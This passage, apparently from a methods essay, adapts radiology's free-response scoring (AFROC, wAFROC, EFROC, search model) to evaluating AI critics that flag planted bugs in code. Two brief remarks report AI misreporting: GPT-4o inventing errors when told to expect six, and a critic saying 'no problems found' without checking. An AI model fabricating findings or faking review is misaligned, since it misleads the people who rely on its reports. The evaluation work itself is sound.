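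The two methods agree because each strip corresponds to particular clean programs. The curve moves right when the cutoff reaches a clean program's highest flag. The first strip appears at a cutoff of 3, the rating of G's highest flag, and its width is G's share of the clean programs. Its average height is the fraction of errors rated above 3 plus half the fraction rated exactly 3. This comes to 2.5 out of eight, or 0.3125, and G's column also has 2.5 points. The second strip matches F's column in the same way, and the last strip matches the columns for E and H.

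Chakraborty and Zhai (2016) prove the equality in general, including for weighted errors, in *On the meaning of the weighted alternative free‐response operating characteristic*. Their theorem is the free-response version of a 1975 result for the ROC curve.

The last strip reflects real observations, even though it lies under a line from the critic's final point to a corner it never reached. The critic read two clean programs, E and H, and correctly raised no flags, which is worth 13 of its 20 points. *Empirical plots from FROC data* shows that leaving out the strip would give a perfect critic a zero, because its curve goes straight up to (0, 1) and the whole area lies under the line from there to (1, 1).

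Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, raise a different problem with the straight lines. The true curve is smooth and usually bows upwards, so lines drawn between a few observed points tend to pass beneath it and underestimate the area. They instead fit a smooth curve, using a model that assumes a critic's marks are independent of one another. They defend this assumption for detection software, where the result at one location is unlikely to affect the others. Independence is harder to assume for a language model that writes its flags as a list, since each new flag can depend on the ones before it. Pair counting on the eight programs does not require this model.

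### Giving each program the same influence

Program A has three of the eight planted errors, so it gets three-eighths of the weight in the AFROC area, while B gets one-eighth. In a critique study, this imbalance arises partly because the researcher chose how many bugs to plant in each program. To learn how the critic performs on programs of this kind, each flawed program should count equally.

The wAFROC does this with error weights that add up to 1 within each flawed program. With equal weights, each of A's errors gets 1/3, B's gets 1, and those in C and D get 1/2 each. The horizontal axis stays the same. The vertical axis becomes

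weighted fraction of errors hit (wLLF) = total weight of hits rated *t* or higher ÷ *K*₂

where *K*₂ is the number of flawed outputs. At cutoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this gives 0.208, 0.292, 0.417 and 0.542. The matching formula for the area is

wAFROC area = (1 / *K*₁*K*₂) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *W*ⱼ ψ(*f*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

where *W*ⱼ is the weight of error *j*. In practice, this means finding each flawed program's average score and then averaging those four scores. The points come from the AFROC table above.

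| Program | Points for each error (out of 4) | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3.5, 1 | 8.5/12 = 0.708 |
| B | 1 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| C | 3, 1 | 4/8 = 0.500 |
| D | 4, 2.5 | 6.5/8 = 0.813 |
| Average | | 0.568 |

The critic's area falls from 0.625 to 0.568 because B, the program on which it did worst, now counts as much as A. The change also affects how much the critic would gain from finding a missed bug. Finding B's bug and rating it 4 would have raised the AFROC area by 0.094 and the wAFROC area by 0.188. Finding A's third bug instead and rating it 4 would have raised the AFROC area by the same 0.094, but the wAFROC area by only 0.063.

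In practice the difference is often small. Chakraborty and Zhai applied both measures to three clinical datasets and got comparable results. *Empirical plots from FROC data* reports both measures for four radiologists who each read images of five types, with at most three lesions per case. Weighting changed their areas by between −0.019 and +0.037, but it reversed the order of two radiologists on one type of image. One led the other by 0.006 without weights and trailed by 0.004 with them.

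AI researchers can use the same weights when comparing models with people. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* uses them when comparing a neural network with human readers, so that patients with more nodules don't dominate the result.

### Weighting errors by severity

The weights needn't be equal. Suppose the bug that the critic missed in program A deletes customer records, while the two it found only print the wrong date. The researcher might give them severities of 3, 1 and 1. Dividing by the total of 5 gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Program A's score falls from 0.708 to (0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 1)/4 = 0.525, and the critic's wAFROC area falls from 0.568 to 0.522.

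*Empirical plots from FROC data* has a nine-case example with a similar miss. One case has two lesions, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and the reader finds only the less important one. That missed lesion accounts for the whole difference between the wAFROC area of 0.743 and the 0.813 that equal weights would have given.

Chakraborty suggests basing the weights on something measurable, such as the death rate for each type of lesion. Software bugs have no comparable measure, so a researcher would have to estimate how much harm each bug would do, and should do so before seeing which ones the critics found.

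These weights are relative to the other errors in the same program. B has only one bug, so that bug has a weight of 1 even if it's a misspelled label, and it counts for more than the bug in A that deletes records. The wAFROC doesn't reflect whether some programs matter more than others. A researcher could report results for serious and minor errors separately.

### Counting false flags on flawed programs

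Neither the AFROC nor the wAFROC uses the false flags on A and B, which is a problem when a study has few or no clean outputs.

The AFROC1 gets around this by using the highest *false* flag on every output, flawed or clean. For programs A to H, those ratings are 2, 4, −∞, −∞, −∞, 1, 3 and −∞. The horizontal axis becomes the fraction of all outputs with a false flag rated *t* or higher, which is 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 as the cutoff falls from 4 to 1. In pairs, each of the eight errors now has eight opponents:

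AFROC1 area = (1 / (*K*₁ + *K*₂)*L*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ψ(*f*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ), with *i* running over all outputs

The errors score 37.5 points out of 64, so the area is 0.586. Weighting errors equally within each flawed program gives a wAFROC1 area of 0.534.

The 0.586 is the average of two results, weighted equally because the dataset has as many flawed programs as clean ones. The errors score 0.625 against the clean programs, as before, and 0.547 against the false flags on the flawed programs, mainly because no error outranks the false flag rated 4 on program B. With four times as many flawed programs as clean ones, and the same behaviour on each kind, the area would be 0.563. Two studies with different proportions of flawed outputs can therefore report different AFROC1 areas for the same critic.

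Sources differ on how few clean outputs justify switching to the AFROC1 or wAFROC1. *UtilFigureOfMerit*, a manual page for Chakraborty's software package RJafroc, reserves both for datasets with no clean cases. *Empirical plots from FROC data* recommends the wAFROC1 whenever diseased cases greatly outnumber non-diseased ones. Its example is software that looks for known criminals in pictures of crowds, where few pictures may lack a target.

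In *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, radiologists looked for abnormalities outside the colon in 49 patients, of whom at most nine were normal cases. When false marks on all patients were counted, the areas under the curve were 0.62 for ultra-low-dose scans and 0.67 for standard ones.

### The exponential version

The AFROC1 still uses only the highest false flag on each output, so the flag rated 2 on program G has no effect. Popescu (2011), in *Nonparametric signal detectability evaluation using an exponential transformation of the FROC curve*, proposed a curve that counts every false flag but still fits in a unit square. This curve, the EFROC, keeps the FROC's vertical axis and replaces the horizontal one with

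1 − exp(−false flags per output)

The minus sign inside the brackets is essential, though *Empirical plots* omits it. With 0.625 false flags per output, the correct formula gives 0.465. Without the minus sign, it gives −0.868, which is impossible because a proportion can't be negative.

If false flags fall on programs at random, following a Poisson distribution with an average of *m* per program, then 1 − exp(−*m*) is the chance that a program gets at least one. The EFROC therefore uses the number of false flags to estimate the fraction of programs with at least one, which the AFROC1 uses directly. For the eight programs, the estimates are 0.118, 0.221, 0.393 and 0.465, and the actual fractions are 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. Connecting the points with straight lines, and the last point to (1, 1), gives an EFROC area of 0.597.

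Chakraborty calls the use of every false flag "a mixed blessing". *Empirical plots* predicts little gain in statistical power, because an output's highest false flag carries more information than one picked at random. Counting false flags on flawed outputs also makes the area depend on the proportion of flawed outputs, as with the AFROC1. Programs with many errors still have extra influence, although the wAFROC's weights would correct that.

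Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration still use the method. In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning and Conventional Material Decomposition Algorithms*, Marupudi and Ghammraoui (2026) tested ways of separating bone-like from soft-tissue-like material in simulated chest X-rays. They took false marks only from images without the target, so the result does not depend on the proportion of flawed cases. Doing the same with programs E to H gives an area of 0.604.

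The study's shortcut for computing the area isn't suitable for free flags. For each target, it computes exp(−n/N), where n is the number of false marks that outrank the target and N is the number of target-free images. The area is the average of these values over all targets. This works in the study because the detector gives every target a score, however low. But a critic that raises no flags has no false flags to outrank any target, so the same calculation would give it a perfect area of 1. The straight line to (1, 1) avoids this.

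### What a silent critic scores

With that line in place, a critic that never flags anything gets the same score on every area except the one under the FROC curve. The table below compares this silent critic with the critic from the dataset, the dataset critic without its false flag on program B, and a perfect critic that finds all eight errors and raises no false flags.

| Area | Critic in the dataset | Without the false flag on B | Silent critic | Perfect critic |
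|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROC | 0.234 | 0.219 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferred ROC | 0.938 | 0.750 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AFROC | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1 |
| wAFROC, equal weights | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AFROC1 | 0.586 | 0.672 | 0.5 | 1 |
| EFROC | 0.597 | 0.660 | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing a mistake should never lower a critic's score, but it does for the FROC and the inferred ROC. Adding false flags can also raise the FROC area but never lower it. In pair form, each false flag is compared with every planted error, and the total is divided by the number of outputs times the number of errors, regardless of how many false flags there are. A perfect critic has no false flags, so its curve is a vertical line and its area is zero. Chakraborty advises against using the FROC area to measure performance at all.

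The silent critic's AFROC area is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie between two ratings of minus infinity. Random ratings also give an area of 0.5 under an ROC curve, but Chakraborty calls it a serious misconception to read an AFROC area of 0.5 as guesswork. A critic that flags every clean program and hits no errors has an AFROC curve that runs along the bottom of the plot, with an area of 0. The AFROC area can therefore range from 0 to 1.

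*Empirical plots from FROC data* defends giving a score of 0.5 to a reader who marks nothing. An expert radiologist may correctly see nothing suspicious in any of the normal cases and also miss lesions that are nearly impossible to see, and that reader deserves credit for the normal cases. The argument is less convincing for an AI critic, because a model that replies "no problems found" without checking anything also gets 0.5. For critiques, it makes more sense to treat 0.5 as the score for having no critic at all.

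A critic that gives all its flags the same rating, hits a fraction *h* of the errors and flags a fraction *f* of the clean programs has an AFROC area of (1 + *h* − *f*)/2. It scores higher than a critic that flags nothing, which gets 0.5, only if *h* is larger than *f*. A critic that finds 40% of the errors but flags half of the clean programs scores 0.45. The critic in the dataset would score (1 + 0.625 − 0.5)/2 = 0.563 without its ratings, so ranking its flags by confidence added 0.063.

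Radiologists can also score near this line. In a second analysis, *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* tested whether the five readers could pick out the abnormalities that might need follow-up, this time counting false marks only on normal cases. The areas were 0.48 for the ultra-low-dose scans and 0.50 for the standard ones. The readers found some of these abnormalities, but their false marks cancelled out the benefit, so they would have scored about the same by marking nothing.

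## Choosing the summary number and the operating point

The critic that read the eight programs scored from 0.234 to 0.938, depending on which area the researcher computed. A study that compares critics should therefore name its figure of merit before anyone sees the results. According to *The FROC should not be used to measure performance*, a chapter of Chakraborty's textbook, most developers of detection software have relied on the FROC curve. Chakraborty recommends the wAFROC area instead.

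### Scores from the FROC curve

The simplest score is the hit fraction at a fixed number of false flags per output. If a team will tolerate one false flag per four programs, it reads the curve at 0.25, where the critic in the dataset hits 0.375 of the errors. Sun and colleagues note that this kind of score is easy to interpret and suits a test with one specific use. But the critic has no score at one false flag per program, because its curve stops at 0.625 false flags per program.

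CAMELYON16, a 2016 competition to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, averaged the hit fraction at ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8 false marks per slide. Bándi, Balkenhol and colleagues (2022), in *Domain adaptation strategies for cancer-independent detection of lymph node metastases*, reused the competition's measures for software that also looks for colon and head-and-neck cancers. Their slides measure roughly 100,000 by 200,000 pixels, so eight false marks on one slide may be tolerable, whereas eight false flags on a 60-line program would be one every seven or eight lines. The number of targets matters too. In the test data used in Russo, Bria and Marrocco (2023), *Gravity Network for end-to-end small lesion detection*, mammograms with calcium specks had an average of 19 each, so a limit of one false mark per image would be very strict.

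Four of the six CAMELYON16 points lie beyond the end of the eight-program curve. The critic's average hit fraction is 0.563 if the researcher carries the last hit fraction forward to those four points, and 0.146 if the researcher counts them as zero.

The partial area, which is the area under the FROC curve up to a chosen number of false flags, has the same difficulty. It is usually divided by that number to give the curve's average height. For the eight programs it is 0.219 with a limit of 0.25 and 0.328 with a limit of 0.5. *Empirical plots from FROC data* objects that the limit is arbitrary. To include every critic, the researcher also has to set the limit where the shortest curve ends, which discards the other critics' data beyond that point.

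### A lax reader and a strict one

Chakraborty shows how much this can matter with a simulation in *FROC vs. wAFROC*. Two simulated readers look at the same kinds of case, 500 without disease and 700 with one or two lesions. One is better at telling lesions from harmless lookalikes but reports only strong suspicions, while the other, lax reader is worse at telling them apart and reports nearly everything. The chapter gives the ends of the curves and the last two rows below. The other figures for the lax reader are approximate because they come from the formulas for the same model in *Optimal operating point on FROC*.

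| | Lax, weaker reader | Strict, better reader |
|---|---|---|
| False marks per case at the end of the FROC curve | 0.826 | 0.049 |
| Lesions hit at the end of the FROC curve | 0.590 | 0.398 |
| Lesions hit at 0.049 false marks per case | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| CAMELYON16 average, last value carried forward | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| ROC area | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| wAFROC area | 0.573 | 0.674 |

The two FROC curves share only a small range of false marks per case. At 0.049 false marks per case, the strict reader finds more than twice as many lesions as the lax reader, but a comparison there leaves out 94% of the lax reader's false marks. The CAMELYON16 average covers the rest of the range, but it puts the lax reader, the weaker of the two, well ahead because it assumes the strict reader would find no more lesions at higher false-mark rates. The ROC areas are nearly equal, with the lax reader's slightly higher.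 Only the wAFROC area both uses all the cases and ranks the strict reader first.

Chakraborty then replaced the strict reader with two others and compared each with the same lax reader:

| Better reader | End of its FROC curve | Lead in wAFROC area | Lead in ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately better, strict | (0.049, 0.398) | 0.101 | −0.005 |
| Much better, stricter still | (0.015, 0.421) | 0.134 | 0.022 |
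| Slightly better, as lax as the other | (0.746, 0.664) | 0.061 | 0.037 |

In the last row, the readers have the same reporting threshold, their FROC curves cover a similar range, and every method ranks them in the same order. *The FROC should not be used to measure performance* accepts the FROC curve in that situation, which can arise with two versions of one algorithm but seldom does with radiologists. It won't arise reliably with AI critics from different companies either, since GPT-5.5 made more than twice as many comments as Claude Opus 4.8 on Litvak's papers.

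Chakraborty's other evidence against the FROC area is harder to reconcile with the simulation. *Empirical plots from FROC data* takes the ROC area as the gold standard and checks which free-response areas rise with it, across four radiologists reading five types of image. The AFROC area rises with it (*R*² = 0.73). The FROC area has almost no relation to it (*R*² = 0.03), and the fitted line slopes downwards. But in the first simulation, the ROC area ranked the lax reader slightly above the better one. The simulation is the stronger evidence because Chakraborty built the readers and knew which was better, although it is only one model of how readers behave.

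### How the reporting threshold changes the area

The wAFROC area still depends partly on how readily a reader reports suspicions. When both simulated readers report every suspicion, the strict reader's area rises from 0.674 to 0.778. The much better reader in the second simulation gains even more, from 0.708 to 0.872. A low wAFROC area can therefore mean that a reader has poor judgment or that it leaves many suspicions unreported.

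Reporting more suspicions doesn't always increase the area. The lax reader's area falls from 0.573 to 0.561 because its remaining suspicions are mostly false. The area rises if the extra flags move the curve's end-point above the straight line from the last observed point to (1, 1). For a critic that hits 40% of errors and flags 5% of clean programs, that line has slope 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. Its area therefore rises if, for each extra 10 percentage points of errors it hits, it flags less than about 16 extra points of clean programs.

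ROC areas have the same problem. The strict reader's area rises from 0.745 to 0.883 with full reporting, which ends the near-tie with the lax reader (0.751). Sensitivity alone is even worse, as *Choosing an appropriate figure of merit* warns, because a strict reader will have lower sensitivity than an equally able lax one.

The practical remedy is to ask every critic to include even its least confident flags. If the extra flags lower a critic's area, the researcher can choose a confidence cutoff on a separate set of outputs and apply it to the test set. Choosing the cutoff on the test set would overstate every critic's performance, probably most for the erratic critics.

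A product team may instead prefer a score that penalizes a critic for reporting few errors. If the critic will ship with a fixed prompt and nobody will adjust its threshold, this tendency is part of the product and should count against it. But a paper shouldn't present that score as a measure of how well the underlying model can spot errors.

### The line to (1, 1)

Almost all of the strict reader's score comes from the area under that straight line. The reader marks at most about 5% of the normal cases and finds 40% of the lesions, so the observed part of the curve contributes at most 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 of the 0.674. For the lax reader, about 60% of the area is under the line.

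Sun and colleagues say that points on the line have no clinical meaning. They draw a confidence band only around the observed part of the curve, but they count the area under the line. This seems like the right compromise. The area fairly credits the reader for leaving normal cases unmarked, but the line is not a reliable guide to what the reader would do with a lower threshold. For example, at the middle of the strict reader's line, the reader would find about 70% of lesions and mark about half of normal cases. With full reporting, the same simulated reader finds 77.5% of lesions and marks slightly under half of normal cases.

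Robert Wagner, who reviewed Chakraborty's papers on the model behind the simulation, proposed testing the line by pressing readers for more marks after they had finished. New points along a straight line would mean the readers were only guessing, while points above it would mean they had withheld information. Chakraborty replied that some images arouse no suspicion at all, so readers have nothing more to report on them. A reader who began guessing on such an image would be following a second decision rule, which the model doesn't allow. Chakraborty also thought the experiment would need a great deal of data and doubted it was worth the effort, since radiologists don't report anything when they see nothing.

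With language models, a researcher can easily run this experiment by asking for more flags on the same programs, matching them, and seeing where they fall. Guessing is a more serious worry with these models, though, because a model may invent errors to satisfy the request, as GPT-4o did when a prompt told it to expect six. If the new flags landed on or below the line, that would be a good reason to stop asking for more.

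### The dispute over FROC and ROC

In 2008, David Gur and Howard Rockette, who had run some of the largest reader studies in radiology, questioned the growing use of free-response methods. Chakraborty replied in *Counterpoint to "Performance Assessment of Diagnostic Systems Under the FROC Paradigm"* (2009), after disclosing that he had had a professional stake in the method since about 1984.

Chakraborty acknowledged that the distance at which a mark counts as a hit is ambiguous, and that it's unclear how to score several lesions of different importance or several views of one patient. The simulations behind the methods also rest on assumptions about how ratings are distributed and leave out "satisfaction of search", the tendency to stop looking after finding one lesion. Chakraborty called these problems research opportunities, and they are the first ones that anyone scoring critiques runs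 into.

The main disagreement was over clinical relevance. Gur and Rockette held that ROC analysis could be more relevant even for some tasks that involve location, such as screening mammography, where the immediate decision is whether to recall the patient. Chakraborty replied that the location found at screening guides the later examination and any biopsy. A study by Black and Dwyer supports this. Cancer is more likely to have spread to one group of lymph nodes on the right side of the chest than to its counterpart on the left. A suspicious finding on the right therefore makes disease more probable than the same finding on the left, but a single verdict for the patient does not record this difference. Chakraborty added that ROC studies had no proven clinical relevance either, since they had raised hopes for computer-aided mammography that some large clinical trials did not confirm.

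In their rejoinder, *Performance Assessments of Diagnostic Systems Under the FROC Paradigm* (2009), Gur and Rockette granted that free-response analysis can be very powerful when the question includes location. But they insisted that greater statistical power is a reason to choose a method only if the method answers the experimenter's question. Stephen Hillis and Chakraborty returned to the issue in a 2017 debate in *Medical Physics*, titled "ROC or FROC? It depends on the research question".

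Gur and Rockette's point about power applies to the two simulated readers. The readers' wAFROC areas differ by 0.101 and their ROC areas by 0.005, and *FROC vs. wAFROC* presents larger gaps like the first as an advantage in power. But if the readers only had to sort cases into "recall" and "don't recall", the near-tie would be the correct result at the thresholds they chose, and the larger wAFROC gap wouldn't help because it measures something else. The same is true for an AI critic that only decides whether a program may be released. If somebody then has to repair the program, location matters too, and Chakraborty has the better argument.

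Gur and Rockette weren't opposed to free-response scoring itself. In 2009, with Andriy Bandos and Tao Song, they published an alternative summary index. It takes the area under the FROC curve, subtracts a penalty for false marks, adds a reward for the fraction of lesions found, and adjusts for the size of the target. The index measures how far a reader outperforms someone who places marks at random. It fixes the worst fault of the plain FROC area, which is that false marks can only increase it. For text, though, the size of the target depends on the matching rule, so the random-marking baseline would mean little without a defensible rule.

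No single index covers everything a user may care about. The AFROC area excludes false marks on diseased cases. The lung software that Sun and colleagues tested had an area of 0.896, with an average of 0.272 false marks per scan without lesions and 0.775 per scan with them. Chakraborty considers false marks on diseased cases less harmful because the follow-up may reveal the real cancer. A programmer who investigates a false flag may likewise find the real bug, but may also change a line that already worked. A results table can include false flags per flawed output in one extra column beside the wAFROC area.

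### Choosing a cutoff from costs

A figure of merit ranks critics across cutoffs, but a working critic needs one cutoff, its *operating point*. For whole-case verdicts, Charles Metz described the solution in 1978. The best point on a smooth ROC curve is where its slope equals

(clean cases ÷ flawed cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If positives and negatives are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best operating point is where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. This point also maximizes the *Youden index*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

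For free flags, let *e* be the average number of errors per program, *M* the cost of missing one, and *W* the cost of checking a false flag. If the critic hits a fraction *h* of the errors and raises *n* false flags per program, then

cost per program = *M* × *e* × (1 − *h*) + *W* × *n*

Lowering the cutoff saves money as long as the slope of the FROC curve is greater than *W*/(*M* × *e*). The FROC curve suits this decision because its axes show the fraction of errors found and the number of false alarms per item, which determine the cost.

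*Optimal operating point on FROC* instead picks the cutoff that gives detection software the largest wAFROC area, and compares it with the Youden cutoff. The chapter's discussion says that the Youden cutoff was stricter in every case, but its tables show two exceptions, both among very weak detectors. Suppose one of the stronger simulated detectors is a critic that reads 1,000 programs containing 100 bugs, and each false flag wastes $20 of a programmer's time.

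| Cutoff | False flags | Bugs missed | Total cost if a missed bug costs $100 | Total cost if a missed bug costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0 | 100 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Cheapest at $100 per bug | 71 | 28.8 | $4,300 | $30,220 |
| Largest Youden index | 106 | 23.5 | $4,470 | $25,620 |
| Largest wAFROC area | 296 | 14.6 | $7,380 | $20,520 |
| Report every suspicion | 500 | 13.5 | $11,350 | $23,500 |

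When a missed bug costs $100, the cheapest cutoff is where the slope equals 20/(100 × 0.1) = 2. The cutoff with the largest wAFROC area costs 72% more, and reporting every suspicion costs more than having no critic. When a missed bug costs $1,000, the wAFROC cutoff is almost exactly right, but only by luck, because the area doesn't depend on either price.

The area can also be nearly the same for cutoffs that a user would find very different. In the chapter's example with real mammography software, the two methods give areas of 0.774 and 0.770. The first cutoff finds 67.9% of lesions with 0.278 false marks per case, while the second finds 62.7% with 0.161.

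In cancer screening, the great harm of missing a cancer justifies moving the operating point to the right. *The FROC should not be used to measure performance* also argues that the relevant part of the curve is the upper right, where sensitivity is high, but its reason is that 99.5% of the cases are free of disease. By Metz's rule, low prevalence favors a point further to the left. At that prevalence there are 199 healthy patients for each one with cancer, so a missed cancer has to be 199 times as harmful as a false alarm to bring the best slope down to 1. By the same rule, a critic that looks for rare but trivial faults should stay near the left edge.

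The costs also determine when a single flag is worth showing. If a missed bug costs $100 and a wasted check costs $20, the chance that the flag is real must exceed 20/(100 + 20), or about 17%. A planted-error study can badly overstate that chance. Suppose the study averages one bug per program, and half of the flags rated 2 are hits. If everyday work has one bug per ten programs and as many false flags per program as the study, there would be one hit for every ten false flags at that rating. The chance would fall to 9%, below the threshold, so the team should hide those flags.

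The number of false flags may also change. At the rates Sun and colleagues measured, their lung software would make 0.52 false marks per scan if half the scans had lesions and 0.32 if one in ten did. A researcher who records false flags separately for clean and flawed outputs can correct for this before setting the cutoff.

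## Separating failure to find an error from failure to recognize it

Lowering the cutoff can recover only the errors that a critic detected but didn't report. The invoice critic never flagged the double discount on line 31, but when it had to rate every block of ten lines, it gave that block a 10, so it had detected a faint sign of a problem there. Another critic might process line 31 and detect nothing. Both would be recorded as missing the same bug, although the first needs to judge possible errors better and the second needs to search more thoroughly.

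Chakraborty's *radiological search model*, published in two papers in 2006, treats failure to find and failure to recognize as separate. It is a statistical version of the account of visual search by Nodine and Kundel, who studied where radiologists look.

### From suspicion to flag

According to *The radiological search model (RSM)*, a chapter of Chakraborty's textbook, a radiologist's peripheral vision first picks out a few suspicious-looking places. Some are lesions and some aren't, and an image may have no suspicious places. The radiologist then looks directly at each place, for about a second according to an older chapter on the model, and marks it if it seems suspicious enough.

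For a critic, the steps are:

1. The number of false suspicions on an output follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events, with an average of λ′.
2. The critic notices each real error with probability ν′.
3. Each suspicion gets a confidence value from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for false suspicions and μ for real ones, so a larger μ means that the critic tells them apart better.
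4. The critic flags every suspicion whose value reaches the reporting threshold, ζ.

Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. A false suspicion reaches the threshold with probability Φ(−ζ) and a real one with probability Φ(μ − ζ).

Chakraborty adds that λ′ and ν′ must depend on μ. Someone looking for the sun in a clear sky finds it at once and has no reason to suspect anything else, whereas someone looking for a faint star will have many false sightings and may miss the star. The model therefore sets λ′ = λ/μ and ν′ = 1 − exp(−μν), where λ and ν describe the observer's own tendency to raise false suspicions and ability to find real targets. This gives the two coordinates of the FROC curve:

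false flags per output = (λ/μ) × Φ(−ζ)

fraction of errors hit = (1 − exp(−μν)) × Φ(μ − ζ)

With λ = ν = μ = 1 and ζ = −1, the critic has one false suspicion per output on average and notices 63.2% of the errors. It reports 84.1% of its false suspicions and 97.7% of its real ones, so it raises an average of 0.84 false flags per output and correctly flags 0.632 × 0.977 = 0.62 of the errors. The lax reader in *FROC vs. wAFROC* had these settings, and its simulated curve ended near this point.

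Sources use these symbols differently. The older chapter uses them as here, but the newer one and *R/rsmFormulae.R*, a code file from Chakraborty's software, drop the primes, so their λ and ν are the λ′ and ν′ above. Entering 1 for all three parameters in that file gives a hit fraction of 0.98 instead of 0.62, because ν = 1 there means that the critic notices every error.

The link between μ and λ′ is also doubtful for critique. A clean program has no error, conspicuous or faint, so the number of false suspicions can depend only on what kind of error the critic expects. When a study mixes obvious and subtle bugs, the critic has no single kind to expect. The parameters λ′ and ν′ are easier to interpret when comparing critics.

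### Why the curve ends

As the threshold falls, both Φ terms approach 1 and the curve approaches the point (λ′, ν′), here (1, 0.632). By then the critic has reported all its suspicions, which never included the other 37% of errors. Chakraborty's 1989 model did not limit false marks in this way, and *The FROC paradigm* now calls that model's fitting method obsolete.

The inferred ROC curve also stops before reaching (1, 1). *ROC predictions of the RSM* shows that a clean output raises no suspicions with probability exp(−λ′), so a critic that reports every suspicion still flags only 1 − exp(−λ′) of the clean outputs, or 63% in the example. It flags 1 − exp(−λ′)(1 − ν′)^*L* of the outputs with *L* errors, which is 86% with one error and 95% with two. A blood test has no such limit because every sample yields a number, so a low enough threshold flags every patient.

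Detection software provides some direct evidence for the early ending. *Operating characteristics predicted by models for diagnostic tasks involving lesion localization* compared the search model with Swensson's older model on four sets of results from mammography software. Both models fitted three of the sets well at high confidence. At low confidence, the search model tended to fit better, and the raw data showed the early ending it predicts. Neither model fitted the fourth set. The early ending is harder to observe with radiologists because they seldom report everything they suspect.

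### Equal scores, different remedies

Two critics can have the same hit rate and the same number of false flags for different reasons. In this invented example, one critic skims and the other reads closely but is a poor judge of what it finds. Both start with a threshold of 1.

| | Skimming critic | Unsure critic |
|---|---|---|
| False suspicions per output (λ′) | 1 | 1 |
| Errors noticed (ν′) | 50% | 96% |
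| Separation of real from false (μ) | 2.75 | 1 |
| **Errors hit** | **48%** | **48%** |
| **False flags per output** | **0.16** | **0.16** |
| Errors hit with the threshold lowered to 0 | 50% | 81% |
| False flags per output at that threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Errors hit if it judged every suspicion perfectly | 50% | 96% |
| Errors hit if it noticed every error | 96% | 50% |

A second pass that tests each suspicion, perhaps by running the code, could double the unsure critic's hit rate but would barely help the skimming critic. Making a critic go through the program one function at a time would help the skimming critic far more than the unsure one.

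*Search and classification performances* proposes a separate score for each stage. *Search performance* is the chance of noticing a lesion times the chance of having no false suspicions on the case (ν′ × exp(−λ′)). *Classification performance* is the area under an ROC curve for telling real suspicions from false ones (Φ(μ/√2)). The skimming critic scores 0.18 for search and 0.97 for classification, and the unsure critic scores 0.35 and 0.76.

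The search score is too harsh on a critic whose suspicions are easy to check. A critic that found every error but also had five false suspicions per output would score 0.007, even if a later test rejected all the false ones. Reporting ν′ and λ′ separately avoids this problem.

The chapter also recommends that radiologists with poor search study many normal images to learn which harmless structures resemble lesions, and that those with poor classification practise on places that someone has already pointed out. Studying normal images addresses false suspicions more than missed lesions, so it probably wouldn't help a critic that skips half the program.

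In *Inverse dependence of search and classification performances in lesion localization tasks*, Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms suggest that radiologists who search poorly compensate by learning to classify better. They found no significant correlation between classification performance and the overall ROC area (average 0.10, *P* = 0.25). Most efforts to improve readers focus on classification, but Chakraborty and colleagues think that work on search might achieve more.

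### Data that tell the critics apart

A single point on the FROC curve gives two numbers, which can't determine four parameters. The researcher also needs some record of the possible errors that the critic considered but didn't report.

In radiology, that record comes from eye tracking. The fraction of lesions the reader looked at closely estimates ν′, and the average number of other places the reader looked at closely per case estimates λ′. Developers of detection software don't need eye tracking because they can see every candidate the program considered, and *RSM fitting* calls estimating the two search parameters from such data trivial. Developers of an AI critic that lists possible errors and then filters them can estimate the parameters the same way if they save the unfiltered list.

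A language model's working notes are a less exact record, though still worth reading. The reviewer in *ProReviewer* logged some errors that it left out of its review, so its search had found them. But a note such as "line 31: fine" doesn't show whether the critic ever suspected line 31, and a model can presumably dismiss a suspicion without writing anything.

The researcher can also ask critics to report errors they only weakly suspect. At a threshold of 0, the unsure critic's hit rate rises to 81%, while the skimming critic's stays near 50%. However, as before, a model may invent errors to satisfy the request.

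A test that gives the critic the locations avoids most of that. The researcher shows the critic two passages, one containing a real error that it noticed and one that it wrongly suspected of containing an error, and asks which has the error. If the critic chooses correctly with probability *P*, then μ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(*P*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The unsure critic would be right 76% of the time and the skimming critic 97%.

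The false passages should be ones the critic itself suspected, because random lines of sound code would make the test easier and μ too large. Chakraborty found this study hard to run with radiologists, because they may remember a lesion they have already found, so each lesion can appear only once. A language model that starts a new session has no such memory, so the experiment is much more practical with AI critics.

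It also helps to show the critic the errors it missed, mixed with sound passages so that being asked about a passage doesn't suggest it contains an error. If the critic recognizes the double discount as soon as someone points to line 31, it probably missed the error because it failed to find it, not because it couldn't recognize it.

One rating per case, with no locations, can be enough to estimate the parameters. A newer version of *RSM fitting* explains that the shape of the ROC curve and its endpoint both depend on these parameters. Fitting the ROC curve worked for radiologists, whereas fitting the FROC curve worked only for software whose developers had every candidate. The method would be weak for a language model that rates nearly everything 95, since its ratings would trace very little of the curve.

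### How well the assumptions suit language models

The Poisson assumption is easy to check from a critic's false flags. If the critic flags each false suspicion independently with the same probability, its false-flag counts should also follow a Poisson distribution, so their variance should equal their mean. For example, a critic that averages one false flag per clean program should leave about 37% of clean programs unflagged. A critic that usually lists five complaints will fail the test because its counts vary too little.

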